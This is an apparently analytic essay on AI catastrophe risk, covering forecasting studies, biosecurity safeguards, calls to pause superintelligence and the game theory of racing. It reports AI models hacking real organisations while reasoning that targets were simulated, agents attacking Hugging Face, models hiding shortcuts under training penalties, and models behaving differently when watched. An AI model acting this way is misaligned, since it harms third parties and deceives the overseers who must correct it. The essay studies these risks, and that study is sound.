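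A model may also do harm because it thinks a situation is only a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models and recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

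*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that the newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Both have studied these models more closely than almost anyone, so their disagreement is a fair sign that the question is hard.

### Why present success might not carry over

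Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that even if the behaviour of today's models has improved, this would not make superintelligence safe. Their argument has two parts.

One is that people will not get a second attempt. As long as an AI system is too weak to overpower humanity, its developers can watch it fail and try again, but the first system strong enough to do so has to be safe already. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground but cannot reach it once it is in flight, and probes often fail despite the testing.

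A low rate of misconduct is not enough if one failure is fatal. If each opportunity is independent, a system that misbehaves 13% of the time is more likely than not to misbehave at least once in five opportunities. At a rate of 0.4%, it takes about 173 opportunities to reach the same point. That is a great improvement for a product, but a superintelligence might have thousands of opportunities in a day. Most of today's covert actions are minor, and this calculation matters only for actions that nobody could undo.

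The other part of the argument is that good behavior in tests may not carry over to a superintelligence. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because it contained energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain none. The taste led people to energy only while their options were limited. Similarly, a model that leaves stray passwords alone in tests may have learned to respect boundaries or to avoid whatever its testers punish, and nobody can tell which until the model has options that no tester gave it. A superintelligence may also be trained differently from today's models, perhaps by a process that other AI systems designed, in which case what worked on Mythos 5.2 would be evidence about a different kind of training.

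In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, partly because of its experience with earlier models. It acknowledges that a model's propensities might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Either would undermine the argument from experience. Anthropic uses that argument to judge current models, which is reasonable, and the dispute is over how far beyond them it applies.

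### Why methods might keep pace

Most developers expect to improve their methods as they go. One such plan, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety & Security* (2025), assumes that AI will not make large sudden leaps as computing power and research effort gradually increase. If that is right, each model will differ only a little from the last, so developers can correct the problems they find and never have to rely on a method they tried only on much weaker systems.

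The Claude models give this some support. Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models, Anthropic and outside testers noticed, and later models in the same year did much better. But people can make this kind of correction only if they survive the bad model. That was easy with Mythos 5, which could not have taken over the world.

Developers also don't rely on training alone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the safeguards on its robots to slices of Swiss cheese, as the survival stories do for humanity as a whole. Each safeguard can improve while remaining imperfect. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, says that the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours for a later generation, a roughly 40-fold improvement.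 The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of work may deter a casual criminal, but it seems unlikely to deter a superintelligence.

The most ambitious hope is that AI will do much of the safety research. It already speeds up other kinds of research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. But AI also brings superintelligence closer. If superintelligence is ten years of research away at the old pace, it arrives in about 5.3 years at 1.9 times that pace. If safety research speeds up equally, people still get ten years' worth of it before then. If safety research speeds up only 1.5 times, they get less than eight years' worth.

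There is some reason to expect safety research to benefit less. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks whose results people can verify, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. People can easily verify that a training program is faster by timing it, but they can't easily verify that a new method will keep a superintelligence honest. Companies could choose now to compensate by giving safety researchers a larger share of the computing power.

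The two sides could agree that progress will be gradual and still disagree about the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves differently once it can get away with more, and this could happen without a sudden jump in ability. Gradualists can answer that other AI systems, as well as people, would be watching such a system, and that behavior learned over many generations of models would probably not vanish at that point. Whether it would vanish is partly an empirical question. The nearest thing to a test is evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is already adjusting its behavior to what it can get away with.

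### What evidence would help

The best evidence that this training carries over to stronger models would be successful predictions. Developers could choose a training method on a weak model, write down how a much stronger model trained the same way should behave, and then test that prediction before adjusting anything. The evidence would be stronger if the method also worked on a model trained quite differently. A second good sign would be models that behave the same whether or not they believe they are being watched, especially if more capable models did so more reliably. Cheema calls this evaluation invariance.

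The pessimists' case would be stronger if each generation of models needed new fixes for old problems, if serious misconduct kept appearing only after release, or if the gap between watched and unwatched behavior grew as models became more capable. The evidence so far is mixed. In Peralice's experiment, that gap grew from four percentage points to 27 in one generation, which is a bad sign, but the result comes from a single task. More encouragingly, OpenAI's six models did better in real use than in tests. Mowshowitz, who is usually critical of AI companies, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low.

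None of this can show directly how a superintelligence would behave, but it could move a reasonable person's estimate of c from, say, 10% up to 30% or down to 2%. On the earlier figures, the risk would fall by 1.35 percentage points if c is 30% and by 0.09 percentage points if c is 2%.

### Would companies do it anyway?

Customers don't want an agent that steals passwords, cheats on its tasks or lies about its results, so a company that sells agents has a strong reason to reduce this behavior even if it doesn't care about extinction. Accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face add to the pressure. A safety researcher who lowers the rate of misbehavior may therefore only be doing what a product team would have done slightly later.

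This is largely right about misconduct that customers notice, but much less so about other kinds. Google's accidental penalty produced a model that *seemed* to take fewer shortcuts, and a customer might have preferred it. Customers also don't pay for a method that starts to matter only when a system could overpower humanity.

Customers can also create pressure to weaken safeguards. They dislike models that refuse legitimate requests, and Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, and if so, everyone benefits. But customers notice a refusal immediately and can't see a small increase in the chance of a disaster, so the commercial pressure to reduce refusals is stronger than the pressure to reduce that risk.

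Safety work that companies want may even increase the risk. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, partly out of concern for safety, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers later used the technique to turn language models into helpful assistants, and it contributed to the success of ChatGPT and the race that followed. It also made the models better behaved. Somebody would probably have developed it within a few years anyway, so both effects may be smaller than they look.

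This implies that outside researchers should mostly leave the commercial problems to the companies. Suppose an outsider contributes to training that lowers the risk by 0.45 points, but the companies would have achieved 95% of that without help. The outsider's effect is about 0.02 points. Now suppose another outsider finds a way to raise the chance of carry-over from 10% to 12%, which no company was looking for. On the same figures, this lowers the risk by 0.09 points, four times as much, although it would not improve any product.

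Outsiders also have an advantage in measurement, because a company has less reason to look for flaws in a test its own model has passed. Apollo helped to test OpenAI's training, the UK AI Security Institute reported the harm Mythos 5 did, and Peralice noticed within days of Fable 5.2's release that the model's good results depended partly on what it was told. This work has become more important as oversight has become harder. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drawing on interviews with 25 experts, treats auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents as separate tasks, each of which could get harder.

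But outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. METR tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, relied partly on information from Anthropic, and let the company review and edit its summary before signing off on the final text. Outside groups may therefore need a law guaranteeing access before they can do the work where they are hardest to replace.

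## A forecast of what safeguards would do, and whether such numbers can be trusted

One way to estimate a safeguard's effect is to ask well-informed people how large the risk would be with it and without it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* did this for epidemics. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities, and if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

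Under the safeguards, AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The major economies would also require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

| What the experts had to assume | Median yearly risk |
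|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but both sets of safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

It is tempting to compare the 0.4% with the 1.5%, which would mean that the safeguards remove 92% of the risk that AI adds. But those two figures assume different AI abilities. The right comparison is with 1.25%:

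(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 89%

Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the 89% may not match any one expert's view. The experts also had to imagine a world that had adopted the safeguards. Such a world might be more careful in other ways too, which could explain some of the difference.

This forecast concerns people who misuse AI, not a superintelligence acting on its own. The safeguards work because an attacker needs both help from an AI model, which can refuse, and DNA from a company, which can check the order. A superintelligence wouldn't need another model's help and might find a way to deceive the company. So the study gives some reason to think people can greatly reduce one danger from AI, but its 89% figure doesn't apply to loss of control.

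### Testing the forecasters

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025.

A later panel made the opposite mistake about what AI would let people do in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps of building a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best language models of mid-2025. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

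| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they knew the work best. When the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

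That 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the original study. The first panel put the risk at 0.3% without assuming anything about AI, and at 1.5% if AI passed the test. o3 had passed it by the time of the second survey, but the second panel also gave 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the panels differed and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that either the first panel overestimated how much passing the test would raise the risk or the second didn't know AI had passed it. If AI adds less risk than the first panel thought, the safeguards would also remove less.

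The laboratory trial doesn't show that AI is harmless to biosecurity. People with AI got further than people without it at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and the models they used are now well over a year old. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models let people with limited training match or outperform experts on biology tasks done at a computer.

### The case against extinction estimates

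Forecasters of epidemics can draw on past epidemics and laboratory trials. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no comparable evidence for estimates of extinction from AI. They don't mind if researchers or companies make such forecasts, but they think governments should not base policy on them.

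Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no useful reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but we can't learn from either whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one from the physics and from thousands of smaller impacts. No tested theory of this kind exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are guesses, and that people have no good reason to trust one over another.

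Forecasters can't earn trust through a good record on extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions wouldn't reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the first forecaster scored better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

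These numbers are so large because 99% of the questions don't help distinguish the two forecasters. A tester who asked only about rare events would need far fewer. Out of 1,000 independent events that each have a 0.1% chance, about one should happen, but the second forecaster would predict ten. So testers can detect exaggeration about rare events in general. The stronger part of the objection is that they can't tell whether someone who is good at judging those events is also good at judging superintelligence.

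The estimates also vary widely, which supports the objection. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side persuaded the other much.

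### Replies to the objection

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied in the comments on the essay that if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about this. The reader agreed that policies should do more good than harm if the risk is negligible, and added that they should also do so if it is high.

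Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom, so they leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. Their burden of proof is a reasonable principle for when a state may coerce people, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A government that decides to do nothing also relies on a rough judgement of the risk, even if it never writes down a number.

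Researchers have tried to give estimates of misuse risk a better basis. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, reference classes and expert judgement. It estimates that if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report arrived at similar medians. This partly answers the objection for bioterrorism, but there are no historical cases of superintelligence to put into such a model.

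Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem, which matters more for anyone deciding what to do. People who estimate extinction risk rarely make clear what they assume will be done about the danger. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it. The probability of an impact would be close to zero, but the engineers would still have to deflect the asteroid. To decide whether to act, people need to know how much acting would change the probability. The epidemic study's questions make it possible to estimate that change, but a single figure for extinction from AI does not.

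### Resilience and better evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer gathering better evidence to averaging people's guesses about the risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They want governments to pay for research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, monitor failures, and support joint projects between researchers who disagree.

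Meanwhile they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to prevent or limit harm whatever its source. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their reply to the writer Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives examples for biology such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Thompson doubts that ordinary measures are enough, because AI develops new abilities that surprise even its makers.

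Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore welcome one of the epidemic study's safeguards, screening DNA orders, as a form of resilience. They would reject another, keeping model weights private, which they call nonproliferation. They think it leaves society dependent on a barrier that fails as soon as somebody leaks a powerful model or finds a cheap way to train one. They also point out that models with public weights are only months behind the best private ones. The study's 0.4% is a forecast with both kinds of safeguard in place, so it can't settle this dispute.

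Resilience can also be a risky choice under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of their proposals would help in any future, but they admit that a few, such as encouraging companies to release open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend those cautiously, and only if governments are ready to change policy.

### Why survival proves so little

Better evidence can't come from simply waiting to see whether humanity survives. Suppose a safety programme is meant to lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. If it works, the chance of survival is 0.91, and if it doesn't, the chance is 0.90. Somebody who thought these possibilities equally likely beforehand should, after humanity survives, put the chance that the programme worked at

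0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.90) ≈ 50.3%

Medical researchers get around this problem by studying many patients. By the usual standards, they would need about 13,500 patients in each group to distinguish a 9% risk from a 10% risk. The risk of an AI catastrophe can't be measured this way, because there is only one world and nobody would be left to record the result if it ended.

The epidemic forecast is also hard to check. If safeguards cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic rises from about 88% to 96%. Someone who began 50% confident that the safeguards worked should therefore be only about 52% confident after a decade without one.

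The steps between a safeguard and a disaster are easier to measure than the chance of the disaster itself. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine that a new laboratory trial had found 25% of novices with AI completing the core tasks, against 5% of those without it. The panel's median estimate of the yearly risk was then 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI made no difference. A trial with 77 people in each group would clearly show the effect of a safeguard that cut the success rate of novices with AI from 25% back to 5%. People would still have to judge how much this reduced the chance of an epidemic, but they would no longer have to guess whether the safeguard made the work harder.

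They can also track smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050. The panel also made a forecast that anyone can check within a few years, about the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. These were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

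Loss of control has fewer steps that people can measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends assessing whether AI systems have the abilities they would need to undermine human control, how often they use those abilities against their developers' wishes, and how likely each promising control method is to work. A fall in recorded misconduct would be encouraging only if models weren't just getting better at hiding it, which is probably what happened in Google's accidental training run.

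### Many safe worlds and a few dangerous ones

Measurements like these are more useful if a middling estimate of risk hides two very different possibilities. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay entered in a contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, argues that it does. Its writer asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a chain much like Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds AI that can do what people can. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that such AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe.

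The writer then had a computer make 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by picking one person's answer at random for each question and multiplying the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Low answers have a larger effect than high ones, because a single step with a 10% chance keeps the product at or below 10%.

The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the results and is easy to misread as the overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose there are ten equally likely worlds, nine with a 1% risk and one with a 90% risk. The geometric mean is also about 1.6%, but someone who doesn't know which world they live in faces a 9.9% risk, the ordinary average. The writer warns against making too much of the 1.6% and cares more about the spread of the results.

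Effort does the most good where the danger is greatest, as in the earlier example of easy and hard worlds. Halving the risk in the one dangerous world lowers the overall risk by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.45 points for halving it in all nine safe worlds.

Finding out which kind of world we are in is also valuable. Suppose a drastic safeguard halves the risk but has drawbacks that people consider as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe. On average it removes 4.95 points of risk, so it isn't quite worth adopting. If research could first reveal which world we are in, people could use the safeguard only in the dangerous one, where it removes 45 points. Since the chance of being in that world is one in ten, the expected gain is (45 − 5) ÷ 10, or four points, all of it due to the research. The essay likewise recommends separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and much more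 work on telling them apart. It suggests starting with whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over.

The method has two weaknesses. It treats disagreement among 42 people as if it showed how risk varies across possible worlds, but those people could all be wrong in the same direction. It also treats the steps as independent, and the writer concedes that the method breaks down when the steps are linked. Such links would raise the average risk but also sharpen the contrast between safe and dangerous worlds, so the advice about where to put effort would still hold.

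### What experts say now

The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in mid-2026 also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The figures are the experts' median estimates.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

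These figures don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because a world where progress is slow may differ in other ways. But optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous, since it leaves less time to adapt.

Other surveys give different numbers, partly because they ask about different events. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the question. The median was about 50%, probably more because of who attended than because of the actual risk. Some researchers who have worked at the leading companies are as worried as that audience. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind,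 who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. It also reports an estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI that explicitly depends on what people do. He puts the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a large survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, with and without further action. According to the news report *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, the experts think 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acts, but only five do with practical safeguards. This is encouraging, but $100 billion in financial losses is enough to count as a catastrophe in the survey, so we can infer little from this about extinction.

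There is less recent survey evidence on how hard alignment is. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, but that was before most of the progress in AI agents. For a more current view, we have to rely on individual researchers. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the evidence so far hasn't ruled out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme, but expresses some scepticism that it is as hard as P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

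Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Greenblatt knows the research well, but his estimate is one person's judgement about a level of effort that the world has never made.

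## Calls to pause, ban or limit superintelligence

Greenblatt's lower figure depends on international coordination, which could include companies and countries slowing down together. Campaigners have asked for this since 2023. No developer is known to have stopped because of them, but by late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing limits themselves.

### Six months

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. OpenAI had suggested that the leading developers might at some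 point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models, and the signers argued that this point had arrived.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers at first, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 30,000. They asked for less than many people assumed. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that companies could continue other research and keep selling their existing systems.

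Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) says that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. In May 2023 Google said it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and in July Musk announced a new AI company of his own. Even so, nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before the six months were up, probably because OpenAI's rivals needed more time to catch up rather than because the letter had worked.

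The letter may have had more effect on the public and on politicians. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The letter came out between the two surveys, but so did GPT-4, and nobody knows how much each contributed. The evidence of an effect on politicians is more direct. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law cited the letter when they called for a world summit on AI. Britain held one that November, though it might have done so without the letter.

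Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not deceive anyone very well or act on their own for long, and he compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His point about experiments is fair, but governments could have used the time to develop ways to verify compliance with a later pause, which the companies' own staff were still asking for in 2026.

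### A ban until two conditions hold

The same institute launched a second appeal on 22 October 2025. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The ban would be narrower than the pause requested in 2023, since companies could keep training stronger models that fell short of superintelligence. But it could last for decades, because it would end only when those conditions were met rather than after six months.

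It would also be harder to apply. A company knows before it starts whether a training run will use more computing power than GPT-4 did, but it may not know whether the result will be superintelligent. The statement also doesn't name anyone to judge whether scientists agree.

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers of the superintelligence statement on its first day, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. The AI Safety Newsletter soon put the total above 50,000 and called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A poll of Americans, quoted in a discussion of plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until somebody had proved it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The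 institute behind the statement released the poll with it, so the answers reflect what people thought before the statement came out. The poll suggests that politicians who wanted a ban would find voters for it, although support might fall if a ban required people to give something up.

Companies kept working towards superintelligence. Within weeks Microsoft had set up a team to build what it calls "humanist superintelligence", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. The phrase is a small sign that developers felt they had to address public fears, but the team also added another competitor to the race to build superintelligence.

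### Why nobody stops first

A developer can want everyone to pause and still refuse to pause alone. Suppose two developers must each choose between pausing and racing without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one developer's payoffs in arbitrary units, and the other faces the same choices.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. The expected payoffs are

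pausing: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Pausing is better only if 4p is more than 2 + p, so p, the chance that the other developer pauses, must be above 2/3. Both developers prefer a joint pause, but if each is only 60% sure that the other will pause, both will race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to settle for a hare.

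Suppose instead that a lone racer gets 5 rather than 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the world economy. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That exceeds the value of pausing, 4p, by 2 − p, which is at least 1, so racing is the better choice even if the rival is certain to pause. Charles Jones thinks AI companies are in this kind of prisoner's dilemma.

Which game developers are in depends partly on what they believe. Winning is worth little to a developer that expects the winning system to kill everyone, but a great deal to one that trusts its own safety methods. Better evidence of danger could therefore turn the second game into the first without a treaty.

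Inspection alone can make pausing worthwhile for developers who race out of fear, but those who race to win also need a penalty. Suppose inspectors catch a developer racing alone early enough for the other to resume work, so that the one who paused gets 1 instead of 0. In the first game, pausing is now worthwhile if the rival is more than 50% likely to pause, down from 67%. In the second game, racing is still better by one unit.

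If inspectors catch a lone racer half the time and the penalty is 4 units, the racer's average payoff in the second game falls from 5 to 3, which makes the payoffs the same as in the first game. If they catch 90% of lone racers, the average falls to 1.4, and pausing is better if the rival is more than about 43% likely to pause.

The more rivals a developer has, the more it has to trust each one to hold back. To be two-thirds confident that nine rivals will all hold back, a developer has to be about 96% confident in each, assuming they decide independently.

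### MIRI's treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with both inspectors and penalties. It would limit the size of AI training runs and stop research that brings superintelligence closer, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The four researchers work at MIRI, which by then had turned from alignment theory to campaigning for a halt.

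The treaty would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs, and would require supervision of training that uses more than 10²². By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the level at which the ban would begin. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to put it under monitoring.

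These numbers are consistent. An H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might get 40% of that. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small cluster that inspectors missed could not do much harm quickly. Training another GPT-4 in three months would take about 6,500 H100s, which are much harder to hide, especially if inspectors have tracked the chips since they left the factory.

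A fixed limit gets weaker as methods improve. If the same training needs only a third as much computing power each year, after three years a run at the limit will achieve what would take 27 times the limit today. This is why the treaty would also ban research, and why its limit is so low. But the research ban is the hardest part to check, because a few people may be able to develop a better algorithm in secret, without the buildings and power lines that a data centre needs.

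Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions and could end with members disabling a violator's data centres. In the game, a heavy penalty like this makes up for imperfect inspection. But a government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret superintelligence project might start a war, and a government that thinks the risk from AI is small would not accept that danger. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

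Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. No state has adopted it, and it has had no visible effect on any developer. Its value so far is that it gives governments a draft to start from if they become frightened, which could save months if that happens late.

### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026 employees of AI companies made a more modest request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the coordination game. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signers has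 since reached 1,171, and they include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan.

Amodei borrowed the phrase for his September essay, which sets out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with regulators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' support where the law makes such agreement difficult. Finally, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which in game-theory terms is verification, though a company that gives evaluators this access learns nothing about what its rivals are doing.

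Amodei says that two developments, neither of them a petition, convinced him: AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He seems to have taken some terms from the staff statement, and perhaps some assurance that his employees would accept a slowdown, but it is hard to credit the campaigners with much more.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that the man asking for a slower race was in the lead. The accord that six AI companies signed with Trump at the end of September lends his objection some support. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution"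 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

### A speed limit on prediction

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment.

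As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, called a token. If it gave probabilities q₁ to qₙ to the n tokens that actually came next, then

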